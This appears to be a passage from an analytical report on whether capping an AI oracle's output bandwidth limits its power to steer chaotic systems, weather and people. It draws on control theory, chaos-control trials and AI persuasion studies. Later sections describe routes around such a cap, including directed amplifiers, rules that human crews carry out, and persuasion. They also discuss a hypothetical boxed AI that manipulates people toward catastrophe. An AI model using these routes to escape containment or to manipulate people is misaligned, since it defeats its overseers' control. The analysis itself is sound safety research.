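In control engineering, the sensor and the controller are often in different places, connected by a limited communication link. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, ask how slow the link can be before no method of coding and control can stabilise the system. The same question applies to an output-bandwidth limit. The AI system observes the world and sends messages through the capped channel, and a machine or person turns each message into a physical push by a fixed rule.

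The answer is the data-rate theorem. If λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ are the growth rates in all the directions in which deviations grow, the channel's rate R has to satisfy

R > (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ) / ln 2.

The right side is the number of doublings per unit of time, summed over the growing directions. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), various researchers obtained this formula for linear systems without noise, and Tatikonda and Mitter proved a more general version. Nair and Evans extended it to noisy systems, where the aim is to keep the average squared deviation bounded.

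*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives a short counting argument for why a slower channel fails. Suppose a deviation x is multiplied by a at each step, and the channel carries one of M messages per step. After n steps, at most Mⁿ message sequences are possible. For each sequence, the starting values that end up inside a target interval of length L fill an interval of length only L/aⁿ. If x starts at random in an interval of length L, its chance of being in the target after n steps is therefore at most (M/a)ⁿ.

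With a = 3 and only two messages per step, the chance after 20 steps is at most 0.03 per cent. This limit holds even if the sender knows the exact starting state and every future disturbance in advance, so a better world model can't raise the chance above it.

Just above the minimum, simple messages are enough. Suppose a is 1.5 and random noise moves x by up to one unit per step. If x is known to lie between −4 and 4, the AI system can send a single bit that says which side of zero x is on, and the receiver pushes x three units towards the other side. An x between 0 and 4 would have grown to between 0 and 6. The push moves that range to between −3 and 3, and the noise widens it to between −4 and 4 again, so the procedure can repeat indefinitely. With unlimited messages, the receiver could keep x within one unit of zero using pushes of at most 1.5 units, so the narrow channel makes control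 less accurate and requires stronger pushes.

Kostina and colleagues show that one bit per step is enough even when the noise has no upper limit, provided very large disturbances are rare enough. The sender occasionally uses a message to report whether x has left its expected range. If it has, the receiver searches wider and wider intervals until it finds x again. A fixed delay doesn't raise the number of messages needed, but deviations grow during the delay. When a is 1.5, the sender can miss up to about 41 per cent of its turns if the missed turns are spread evenly.

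Suppose deviations in a system double every day in three independent directions. Each direction contributes one bit a day, so holding the system to a chosen path requires more than three bits a day. In one day, a small cube of possible states grows to eight times its volume. To bring the uncertainty back to its original size, the AI system has to report which eighth of the larger cube contains the state. That takes three bits, and any noise adds to the requirement. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, over noisy channels, each direction in which deviations grow needs its own reliable stream of messages. Directions in which deviations shrink need no messages, but they don't reduce the total.

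At 2 bits a day, the chance of still being near the path halves every day, and after 30 days it is at most about one in a billion. A total allowance of 30 bits lasts about ten days, and then the deviations grow uncorrected. An allowance of 28 bits once a week meets the average requirement, but each deviation grows 128-fold between messages, so the AI system would have to push much harder and accept much larger errors. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) gives the exact conditions for channels whose rate changes over time.

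Instability therefore reduces the force a controller needs but sets a minimum rate of output. For example, balancing a pendulum upside down takes very little force but continual corrections, while holding it out to one side takes a constant force but no further messages. An AI system capped below the minimum rate can't hold a chaotic process to a chosen path, however well it understands the process.

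The minimum bandwidth needed to control the weather would be enormous. If a deviation in one cloud's position doubles every hour, which fits Lorenz's estimate for fine detail, correcting it takes at least 24 bits a day, and correcting 1,000 such deviations takes at least 24,000.

This protection depends on the corrections having to pass through the capped channel. An AI system that recommends a thermostat setting needs only a few bits to hold a room's temperature for years, because the thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. A designer who relies on the data-rate theorem therefore has to check what else could supply the feedback. If the person who acts on the AI system's answers also watches the result and adjusts, the number of output bits no longer limits how long the effect lasts.

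### Holding one coarse variable

Few aims require an AI system to control every cloud. It might care only about average rainfall in a region, or whether a hurricane reaches a certain coast. We can learn little about such aims from the data-rate theorem for linear systems. *Invariance Properties* points out that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, even though similar methods work for all three in linear systems.

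Holding a coarse variable can take less bandwidth because it may involve only a few growing directions, and these may grow slowly. If errors in a large-scale weather pattern double every three days, as Lorenz estimated, each direction adds a third of a bit per day to the required bandwidth, compared with 24 bits per day for a cloud whose deviation doubles hourly. The AI system can leave the clouds uncontrolled. Their effects on the large-scale pattern then act as noise, and the system has to correct the pattern whenever it drifts too far.

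A coarse outcome may also be fairly likely without any steering. Under the counting bound, making an outcome certain takes at least log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its probability under random messages. Suppose a coast has a 10 per cent chance of being hit by a hurricane each year, independently of other years. It then has a 35 per cent chance of going a decade without a hit, so the minimum needed to guarantee that outcome is only about 1.5 bits over the ten years. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the minimum is ten bits. Any particular path of the entire atmosphere over a decade is so improbable in advance that no realistic number of bits would be enough to keep the atmosphere on it.

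These figures are minimums, and an AI system with a poor forecast may need far more. But they show that a cap too low to control the details of a chaotic system can be high enough to control a broad feature of it.

### Corrections smaller than the disturbance

With feedback, a controller doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, but its pushes usually still have to be at least as strong as the noise. Suppose again that a deviation is multiplied by a at each step and that noise then shifts it by up to B units in either direction. In the worst case, a state C units from the centre moves to aC + B. To bring it back within C, the controller needs a push of at least B + (a − 1) × C, which is always more than B. An oracle whose only physical effect is to move air by speaking therefore can't keep the weather on a chosen path, even if it gives a new answer every morning, because far larger disturbances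 enter the atmosphere between answers.

That calculation assumes that the goal is to keep the state near one particular point. In partial control, the goal is only to keep the state out of an unwanted region, and the corrections can then be smaller than the disturbances.

Capeáns, Sabuco and colleagues (2016), in *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations*, tested it on Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model of convection. With the settings they chose, the fluid circulates chaotically for a while and then settles into a steady rotation in one direction or the other. They treated steady rotation as the unwanted outcome and tried to keep the motion chaotic. To simplify the problem, they recorded only successive peaks of one variable, z, which stay between 27.3 and 30.7 while the motion is chaotic.

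Before control starts, a computer works out a safe set, a collection of states from which the controller can always avoid escape. It begins with the whole chaotic region and removes every state from which some permitted disturbance could carry the system too far outside the region for a permitted correction to bring it back. Shrinking the region can make other states unsafe, so the computer repeats the test until it finds nothing more to remove, which took four rounds in this case. During control, the controller observes where the disturbance has taken the state and, if necessary, moves it to the nearest part of the safe set.

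With disturbances of up to 0.080, corrections of up to 0.055 were enough to keep the motion chaotic indefinitely. With much smaller corrections, no safe set existed. The method works because the safe set can consist of many pieces scattered across the region. A disturbance may push the state far from the piece it was heading for, but another piece is close by, and the controller can use any piece.

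*Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018), a review by some of the same researchers, reports similar results for the Hénon map (a chaotic map with two variables) and the Duffing oscillator (a model of a periodically driven vibration).

| System | Largest disturbance | Largest correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, peaks of z | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.69 |
| Lorenz, crossings of a plane | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
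| Lorenz, at fixed time intervals | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Hénon map | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.08 | 0.0475 | 0.59 |

In partial control, the corrections are only about 30 to 40 per cent smaller than the disturbances, so the method wouldn't help an oracle whose effect is billions of times smaller than the noise. The examples all have at most three variables, a known upper limit on the disturbances and a controller that can act directly on the state. Correcting more often doesn't necessarily help. When Capeáns and colleagues applied corrections to the Lorenz system at fixed intervals, they found no safe set for intervals shorter than 1.2 of the model's time units, because stretching and folding the states into the necessary pattern takes that long. With much longer intervals, the disturbances grow too large.

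The controller also can't fully determine how the fluid circulates, because its corrections are weaker than the disturbances. It can only keep the fluid from settling into steady rotation. That may be enough for some purposes. The researchers mention voltage collapse in power grids and species extinction as cases where a chaotic phase can end in a lasting change that people would want to prevent.

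Capeáns and colleagues limited the size of the corrections but not the number of bits needed to specify them. The counting bound suggests that merely preventing escape could require very little output. If an uncontrolled system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping at each step, preventing escape takes at least 0.15 bits per step. By comparison, keeping a system on a chosen path takes at least one bit per step when deviations in a single direction double at each step.

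## Steering trials in the laboratory, in simulated weather and in spaceflight

Physicists have steered chaotic devices since 1990, and meteorologists have more recently tried similar methods on simulated weather. The trials let us compare the pushes a controller needed with the state error and noise it faced.

### Ribbons, circuits and lasers

William Ditto and his co-workers were the first to confirm the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method, using a magnetoelastic ribbon 10 cm long and 0.025 mm thick. *The control of chaos*, a review by Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), describes the experiment. Ditto's group clamped the ribbon's lower end and applied a magnetic field that rose and fell 0.85 times a second, which made the ribbon sway chaotically. A light sensor measured the ribbon's position once per cycle of the field, with an error of 0.005 volts.

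Ditto's team recorded 2,350 successive readings from the ribbon and plotted each one against the next, without relying on equations for its motion. They found a fixed point in the plot, then used nearby readings and small changes to the field to estimate the two numbers that the method needs. After that, the controller made one adjustment per cycle, of at most 9 per cent, and held the ribbon to the repeating motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. Even if each adjustment had carried only one bit, the controller would have output more than 200,000 bits.

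The controller still had to wait for the ribbon to wander close to the chosen motion before it could act. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment to use small pushes to take a chaotic system rapidly from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one. The chosen state has to be accessible, so this targeting can't produce something the system would never do. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found that a simple version of the procedure also works despite noise, provided that a one-variable map approximately describes the system.

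According to Boccaletti and colleagues, targeting can shorten the time a chaotic system takes to reach a chosen state by orders of magnitude. In one simulated mechanical system, where small differences grow in two directions, the state would take roughly 100 billion steps to enter a certain tiny region by chance. Small changes to a single parameter brought it there in 35 steps on average.

The saving requires output from the controller. The chance of entering the region by luck within 35 steps is about one in three billion, so by the counting bound, the controller needs at least 31 bits to make entry certain. With only ten bits in total, the chance could be no higher than about one in three million, however good the controller's forecasts were.

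In an electronic circuit built around a diode, adjustments of about 0.5 per cent held short cycles, but the longest cycles, which lasted more than 20 times the basic period, needed adjustments of about 10 per cent, and these distorted the motion. In a strongly chaotic laser, the controller lost control if the power supplied to the laser changed, and the experimenters had to readjust it. All these devices are small, and a few measured quantities describe their motion well. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control chaos spread out in space, as in a turbulent fluid.

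### Why the controller must not see the truth

The atmosphere is such a fluid, and people tried to control its storms long before anyone had a theory of how to control chaos. In September 1961, an aircraft seeded the eyewall (the ring of tall clouds around the eye) of Tropical Cyclone Esther with silver iodide. A second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy near there. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, recount that US researchers pursued the idea until 1981 without confirming a robust effect. One difficulty is that a real storm happens only once, so nobody could observe what Esther would have done without the silver iodide.

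Most earlier studies of storm control simulated a storm with and without an intervention and treated the run without it as the true future. Sawada and colleagues object that these "perfect model" experiments assume infinite predictability, because the simulations often run past the time at which any real forecast would have failed. Someone who designs an intervention this way is like the person with an exact copy of Lorenz's program, who can run both versions and keep the better weather. The comparison can show that the intervention changed the storm, but not whether anyone could have chosen it in advance, because the method assumes that someone could.

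By this report's definitions, these studies measure influence but report it as steering. Sawada and colleagues describe the underlying dilemma as the atmosphere's "dual nature of both controllability and unpredictability".

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) proposed a fairer test. It adapted a method that meteorologists use to estimate the value of a new satellite sensor before launch. One simulation, called the nature run, stands in for the real atmosphere, and the forecasting system receives only simulated observations of it, with random errors added. In a control simulation experiment, the controller estimates the state from these observations, makes its own forecasts and chooses a push, which the experimenters add to the nature run and which may fail if the forecasts are wrong.

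This removes the controller's perfect knowledge of the state. But experimenters often use the same equations for the nature run and the forecasts, so the controller may still have perfect knowledge of the laws, which real forecasters lack.

### Staying on one wing of the butterfly

Miyoshi and Sun tried the method on Lorenz's three-variable convection model, whose chaotic motion resembles a butterfly when plotted. The state loops around one wing, then crosses to the other at irregular times. The controller had to keep the state on one wing.

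Every eight time steps, or about nine times per loop, the controller received a reading of all three variables, each with a typical error of 1.4. It combined the readings with an ensemble of three slightly different simulations, which reduced the error in its estimate of the state to 0.32. It then ran the simulations forward, by about four loops in the best version. If at least one crossed to the other wing, the controller applied one push at each of the seven steps before the next reading, using the difference between a simulation that crossed and one that stayed to set the direction of the pushes. Otherwise, it did nothing.

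Pushes in random directions were ineffective, but well-chosen pushes worked even when very small. Pushes of 0.03 per step kept the system on its wing in 39 of 40 runs of 1,000 readings each, while pushes of 0.02 did so in only two. Pushing either of two variables alone also worked, with pushes slightly above 0.04, or about an eighth of the state error.

The rule that a push can be aimed through chaos only if it is larger than the state error applies to a single push, so this result doesn't contradict it. Seven pushes of 0.04 in the same direction add up to 0.28, which is nearly as large as the error, and the controller could keep pushing after the next reading. Many of its pushes didn't prevent the crossing they were meant to. When Miyoshi and Sun left those pushes out as a check, small pushes controlled the system much less well, so the accumulated effect of the omitted pushes had mattered.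 The target was also coarse, since the controller didn't have to put the state at any particular point on the wing.

The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about 2.5 loops, because a crossing takes about 2.3 loops to develop. Stronger pushes did not make up for poor timing. At 0.5 per step, the system stayed on its wing in only 21 of 40 runs.

The controller did better when it could read only the variable x. Its state error almost tripled, to 0.91, yet with pushes between 0.03 and 0.1 it succeeded in all 40 runs. A later study by Yohei Sawada, who also led the cyclone study, suggests a likely reason. The method needs a varied ensemble because it has to find both a simulation that crosses and one that stays. Better readings make the three simulations more alike, which may give the controller less warning. Reading only z is not enough to estimate the state, because the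 two wings are mirror images with the same values of z, and the controller can't determine which one the system is on.

Small differences in the Lorenz model double about once per loop, and a run lasts about 107 loops. By the data-rate theorem, holding the system to one exact path would therefore take at least very roughly 107 bits per run. The controller in the trial sent far more than this minimum, since each push consisted of up to three decimal numbers.

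The later study, *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024), replaced the comparison of two simulations with a calculation that uses the whole ensemble. Weather forecasters already have software that works out which present state agrees best with a new observation. Sawada gave it a fictitious future observation in which the system was on the desired wing. The software then worked out which present state would agree best with that observation, and the push was the difference between this state and the estimated one.

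With a single variable, the calculation amounts to finding the push u that minimises

u²/σ² + (r − f₀ − g × u)²/C.

Here σ is the uncertainty about the present state, r is the desired future value, and f₀ is the value forecast without a push. The number g is the factor by which a push grows before the target time, and C is a setting that determines how heavily a miss counts. If C is very small, missing the target counts for almost everything, and the solution is approximately

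u ≈ (r − f₀)/g.

In a chaotic system, g grows with the length of the forecast, so a controller that looks further ahead needs smaller pushes. Sawada found this when he varied the forecast from 10 to 300 steps. With a sufficiently small C, the system stayed on the chosen wing through all 16,000 readings. The earlier method sometimes failed the same test, even with its best settings, and according to Miyoshi and Sun it needed forecasts of at least about 200 steps. Longer forecasts also restricted the motion more. With 300-step forecasts, the system settled into a nearly repeating loop covering only a small part of the wing.

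The formula may also explain why long forecasts can mislead a controller. It assumes that doubling a push doubles its eventual effect, which holds only while the effect is small. After several loops, a slightly larger push may send the system to a very different state. In one of Sawada's tests with 300-step forecasts, the system left its butterfly-shaped set of states. He found that long forecasts combined with a heavy penalty for missing the target sometimes made the calculated pushes unstable once the system was on the wrong wing. However, an even heavier penalty worked at the same forecast length, so there was no simple threshold.

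*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) showed that small pushes designed in advance could prevent extreme events in a larger system, even when the observations were incomplete and inaccurate.

### Adding noise and seasons

In the two butterfly trials, the nature run followed the model's equations exactly between pushes. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, disturbed the state at every step by a random amount proportional to its size. They used a model that Lorenz published in 1984, with one variable for the strength of the jet stream and two for large eddies that draw energy from it. They varied the temperature difference between equator and pole to imitate the seasons, and tested a controller meant to keep the eddies from becoming extreme.

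One of their controllers used a statistical description of the system instead of its equations. They fitted this description to a long uncontrolled run, and it sorted the system's states into nine types, one of which accounted for more than 90 per cent of the extreme eddies. The controller estimated the probability that the system would enter this type within the next few steps, and pushed only if that probability was too high. It pushed in 2.5 per cent of steps, and the largest eddies became substantially weaker.

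Another controller acted whenever small differences were about to grow unusually fast, and it kept the eddies below the danger threshold in all four seasons. The two warning signs largely coincided because differences grew fastest in the dangerous type of state.

Even rare interventions add up to a non-negligible output. A run lasted 2,000 steps, so 2.5 per cent is 50 interventions. Specifying which 50 steps to use takes about 330 bits, before counting the size and direction of each push. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the controller could observe all the variables directly, which no weather forecaster can do.

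They think searching for the best pushes with a full physical model of the atmosphere would take too much computation, and hope to use machine-learning weather models instead. Those models are fast enough, but the ones Selz and Craig tested would misjudge the effects of small pushes.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues applied Sawada's method to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone, the first such use that they know of. The simulation covered a region 2,000 km on each side, divided into 5-km squares with 50 layers of air above them. They prepared 101 starting states that differed only in small random changes to the moisture at each height. They chose one at random as the nature run and used the other 100 as the controller's ensemble.

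The controller received hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity from about a million locations, at every other grid point horizontally and vertically. The wind readings had a typical error of 0.1 metres per second. No real storm at sea is observed nearly this well.

After four days of observation, the controller could intervene once an hour for three days, or 72 times in all. Each time, it made a one-hour forecast and looked for changes that would raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, since a higher central pressure means a weaker storm. It could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the centre.

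Sawada and colleagues tested how small the treated area could be. For each grid square, they divided the controller's proposed change in moisture by the uncertainty about the moisture there, and applied the change only where this ratio reached a set fraction of its highest value. At a fraction of zero, the controller treated nearly all the squares around the centre. The storm weakened at every fraction tested up to 0.925, although it took longer when the treated area was small. The intervention failed at 0.95, the highest fraction tested.

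At the sparser successful settings, the area treated in any one hour could be smaller than 1,000 km², or 40 grid squares. An earlier study of cooling the ocean to weaken cyclones concluded that about 100,000 km² would need to be cooled, which made the idea infeasible. Part of this hundredfold difference arises because the smaller figure covers only one hour. The treated patch moved from hour to hour, and 72 hourly patches of 1,000 km² would cover 72,000 km² if they didn't overlap.

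The pushes were also large. They reduced the moisture in the lowest 500 metres of air by about half a gram per kilogram, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 per cent. Over 1,000 km², that is almost 300,000 tonnes of water vapour. Sawada and colleagues mention that thin chemical films on the water can halve evaporation under ideal conditions, but they don't claim that their scheme is practical. Moving the equipment to a new patch every hour would also be difficult.

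It isn't clear how much chaos contributed to the result. The most effective patches lay about 250 km from the centre, near the strongest clouds. Drying the air there reduced condensation in the eyewall, which left less heat to drive the storm. That chain of causes is understandable, and a one-hour forecast leaves little time for a small change to grow. The controller's skill was mainly in finding where removing moisture helped most.

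The trial also involved only one storm, and the same model produced both the storm and the forecasts. Sawada and colleagues left estimating the overall success rate to later work, and without that rate we can't tell whether the failure at 0.95 was due to a real limit or bad luck.

For an AI system with an output cap, the number of bits may be a bigger obstacle than the forecasts. About 31,000 grid squares lie within 500 km of the storm's centre, so naming one as the middle of the next patch takes 15 bits. Naming 72 patch centres takes about 1,080 bits, even if the shape of the patch and the amount of moisture to remove are fixed in advance. The system could save some bits by giving only the patch's movement since the previous hour.

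### A detour to a comet

In 1985, NASA's ICE spacecraft became the first to visit a comet. Under its original name, ISEE-3, it had studied the solar wind from near L1, a point between Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can keep pace with Earth. L1 is one of the Lagrange points, where gravity and orbital motion balance, but the balance there is unstable. According to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, a tiny nudge at such a point can change a spacecraft's path considerably using very little fuel. NASA found ICE's route by trial and error, presumably on computers, before physicists had worked out the theory. It later used a more systematic version of this method for Genesis, a mission to collect solar wind particles. *Control of chaos and its relevancy to spacecraft steering* describes how to extend chaos control and targeting to such low-energy routes.

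Space suits this kind of steering. The gravity of a few bodies, whose masses and positions astronomers know well, accounts for nearly all of the motion. There is no turbulence, and the other main disturbances, such as the pressure of sunlight, are weak and fairly steady. Instability also develops slowly. According to the equations of motion, a small displacement near L1 doubles in about 16 days.

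For example, suppose navigators can predict the spacecraft's position a week ahead to within 10 km. An engine burn that changes its speed by one metre per second moves it about 600 km from where it would have been by then. That displacement is 60 times the prediction error, so navigators would have a window of almost six doublings of the error, or about three months, for aiming a single burn. A few dozen bits would be enough to specify the burn.

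Keeping a spacecraft near L1 takes even less output. Deviations grow in only one direction, so the data-rate theorem requires at least about two bits a month. An AI system limited to ten bits a day could easily do this if an engine was available to carry out its instructions.

### State error, output and noise compared

| Trial | Knowledge of the state | Interventions | Fresh noise | Knowledge of the laws |
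|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetoelastic ribbon | One reading per cycle, error 0.005 volts | One per cycle, over 200,000 in all | Laboratory noise | Local rule fitted to readings |
| Miyoshi and Sun | Estimate with an error of 0.32 | Up to seven between readings | None | Exact equations |
| Sawada | Readings with the same errors | One per reading, 16,000 in all | None | Exact equations |
| Liu and colleagues | All variables observed | In 2.5 per cent of steps | At every step | Statistical model, in one version |
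| Sawada and colleagues | About a million locations an hour | One per hour, 72 in all | None | Same model as the storm |
| ISEE-3 | Tracking from Earth | Occasional engine burns | Weak | Well-known gravity |

Each simulated weather trial was easier than controlling real weather in at least one way. In the butterfly and cyclone trials, the controller had imperfect readings but used the exact laws and faced no fresh noise. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, it faced fresh noise but could observe every variable. A controller of real weather would face imperfect readings, imperfect laws and fresh noise together, and success in easier conditions doesn't show how quickly its performance would decline in harder ones.

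The ribbon is better evidence on this point, since it was a real object and the controller had to learn its behaviour from noisy readings. But the controller could correct each deviation before it grew large with just one reading and one adjustment every 1.2 seconds. The atmosphere has vastly more directions in which deviations can grow, and nobody can measure them all.

In every trial, the pushes also reached the system essentially as the controller specified them, which is not guaranteed for an oracle's spoken answer.

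Every controller in the table except the spacecraft's relied on many corrections. Limited to ten bits of output in total, the cyclone controller couldn't have specified even its first patch of sea.

As with the thermostat, a cap would offer less protection if someone could turn the controller's behaviour into a rule. The interventions in the cyclone trial followed a pattern of removing moisture about 250 km from the centre, on the side with the strongest clouds. Sawada and colleagues didn't test whether a fixed rule would work as well as hourly calculations. If it did, an AI system could send the rule in one sentence, and a crew with its own radar and equipment could apply it for three days without further messages.

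## When people and institutions carry the effect

An oracle's answers affect the world mainly through people, who read an answer, believe or doubt it, and act on it. Their actions have far larger physical effects than the sound of a spoken answer. For example, a crew that treats a storm for three days because of one sentence greatly amplifies that sentence's effect, and anyone who can read the sentence can roughly foresee what the crew will do.

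### Mixing and directed amplifiers

Mixing amplifiers and directed amplifiers both make small causes large. In a mixing amplifier, such as the atmosphere, nobody can foresee the direction of the result without detailed knowledge of the starting state. In a directed amplifier, the message itself determines the direction. Examples include an instruction that people obey, a rumour that a bank is about to fail, and a program that a computer runs.

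The sender has to know the state of the world to use a mixing amplifier, because the message that leads to the target changes from one state to the next. A directed amplifier requires the sender to know much less, since the same message leads to the target in nearly every state. For example, if an oracle tells 200 office workers to leave the building, they leave regardless of how the air molecules are moving.

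Language can work this way because listeners ignore small differences. Two speakers who say "leave" move the air differently, yet everyone hears the same word. Differences in pronunciation therefore have no lasting effect, while the choice between "leave" and "stay" determines whether the building empties. A world model's wind errors don't matter here, even though the earlier estimate put them at 33 billion times the effect of a syllable. The model needs to be right about the listeners, such as whether they trust the oracle, and an AI system might infer this from a short description of the office.

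The 2^n bound offers little protection here, for the same reason as in the two-valve example. If "leave" is one of two permitted answers, even a random choice would empty the building half the time.

Many processes contain both kinds of amplifier. Customers who hear that their bank is failing will predictably withdraw their money, but whether the rumour spreads beyond the first few people may depend on chance meetings. The government's response after the bank closes is even harder to predict. Someone who starts the rumour can steer the first stage but only influence how the government responds.

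### The changed tone of voice

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a plan that depends on a long chain of small effects. An AI confined to a box says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone. This starts a sequence of events that no human could understand, which ends with someone building nanofactories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson, the main authors, know the story only from conversation and haven't found it in writing. They call it ridiculous because some event in the chain will interact with a chaotic system, and no intelligence could predict the rest well enough to carry out the plan.

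This is a strong objection to steering. A listener's reaction to a tone of voice also depends on how she slept and who called her that morning. If the chain passes through even one mixing amplifier whose state the AI doesn't know, disaster is about as likely after one tone as after another, just as Park's tornado is about as likely with the butterfly's flap as without it. The objection doesn't rule out influence, since a different tone may still lead to a very different history.

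It also assumes that the AI has to aim the whole chain in advance, so it works best against an AI whose total output allowance is too small for later corrections.

Heninger and Johnson say that the story is not a crux for many people, and they offer their list of affected arguments as a "springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions". They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that systems with many variables are chaotic. They think markets probably involve some chaos, but prefer to explain their unpredictability by the way traders look for patterns and respond to them.

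### Chaos in the brain

When an AI system's output acts through people and institutions, it first affects the user's brain. According to AI Impacts, individual neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in the sense organs can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Electrical recordings of the whole brain also look unpredictable, but chaos in them is hard to tell from noise except in unusual cases such as an epileptic seizure. Where neurons are chaotic, the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), is typically less than a second.

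Heninger and Johnson infer that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. Under the growth law, if the Lyapunov time is one second and no new noise enters, a copy that starts with errors of one part in a billion would match the brain for about 21 seconds. In either case, the copy would stop matching long before an ordinary conversation ended.

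An AI could try to manipulate a person by emulating them, testing many messages on the emulation and sending the one that works best. Heninger and Johnson argue that this method is impossible if emulation is impossible. They also think an AI would be less likely to find an image or text that triggers a precise response. The best model of a person might then be rules of thumb about how people behave, just as historical averages forecast the weather better than a detailed simulation beyond the prediction horizon. In that case, they think people might be harder to manipulate than some fear.

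Heninger and Johnson qualify the argument in several ways. The parts of the brain that matter for a given response may not be chaotic. Even chaotic activity may have predictable statistics. Those statistics could themselves drift chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson make no strong claim about whether they do. People also predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are alike. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how well the most capable human brainwashers do, but had not done so when they wrote.

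Readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* thought its conclusion didn't follow. One pointed out that people manipulate each other all the time, and many are very good at it without being superintelligent. Another accepted that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but thought it crazy to expect such a forecast anyway. A manipulator only needs to know which message is more likely to work, and experiments can measure how well that can be predicted.

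### Fourteen minutes of argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems can change people's minds, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

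The AI systems moved attitudes by about 14 points relative to the control group. Randomly recruited people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had helped to choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The AI systems were more persuasive on all ten topics and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

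The direction of the effect was therefore foreseeable, and the AI systems produced it without emulating anyone's brain. They had a general instruction to persuade by providing information. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), studies disagree about how much tailoring messages to the individual helps. One found a significant gain from fitting a message to the reader's psychological profile, while a large earlier study led by Hackenburg found only small effects.

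Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI. An AI that needed to convert one particular opponent would therefore have roughly even odds. If it talked to 1,000 similar opponents who responded independently, it could expect to convert about 480, and the total would usually be within 32 of that. This forecast is much more useful to an AI system trying to win a referendum than to one that needs a specific guard to open a door.

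Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what amounts to an output-bandwidth limit. The unrestricted AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers cut the average to 55 words and made each reply take roughly 92 seconds, about as long as a debater's. The AI systems lost their entire advantage over debaters who had practised with a coaching tool. Their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to about ten, so the limit removed less than a third of the effect while cutting the number of words by more than four-fifths.

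The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A designer who lets an oracle write short paragraphs shouldn't expect the short length to prevent persuasion, or expect readers to notice which claims are false.

A cap of a few bits is much tighter than anything in the trial. Even the restricted AI systems wrote about 350 words per conversation, or about 17,000 bits at eight bits per character. They also got feedback, because they saw each reply before writing the next message. An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't supply arguments, so its influence depends on the trust that people already place in its answers.

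In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect thus extended to a real action, though one that cost participants at most £1.

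Most of the persuasion didn't last. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. No effect on a new donation decision was detectable after about 4.5 months either. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* had anticipated something like this, writing that if chaos in a person's mind means that an AI has to keep intervening to maintain its influence, then "a nature retreat is enough to clear their mind". The decay means that an AI system probably has to keep talking to people to keep them persuaded, and a cap on total output would limit that. It doesn't show that chaos was the cause, because people also forget.

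### When people copy each other

The forecast of 480 converts depends on each person deciding independently. If people copy each other, a few early choices can change the total, and averaging over a large crowd no longer removes the uncertainty.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Each world had its own download counts, starting at zero, so the same market ran eight separate times.

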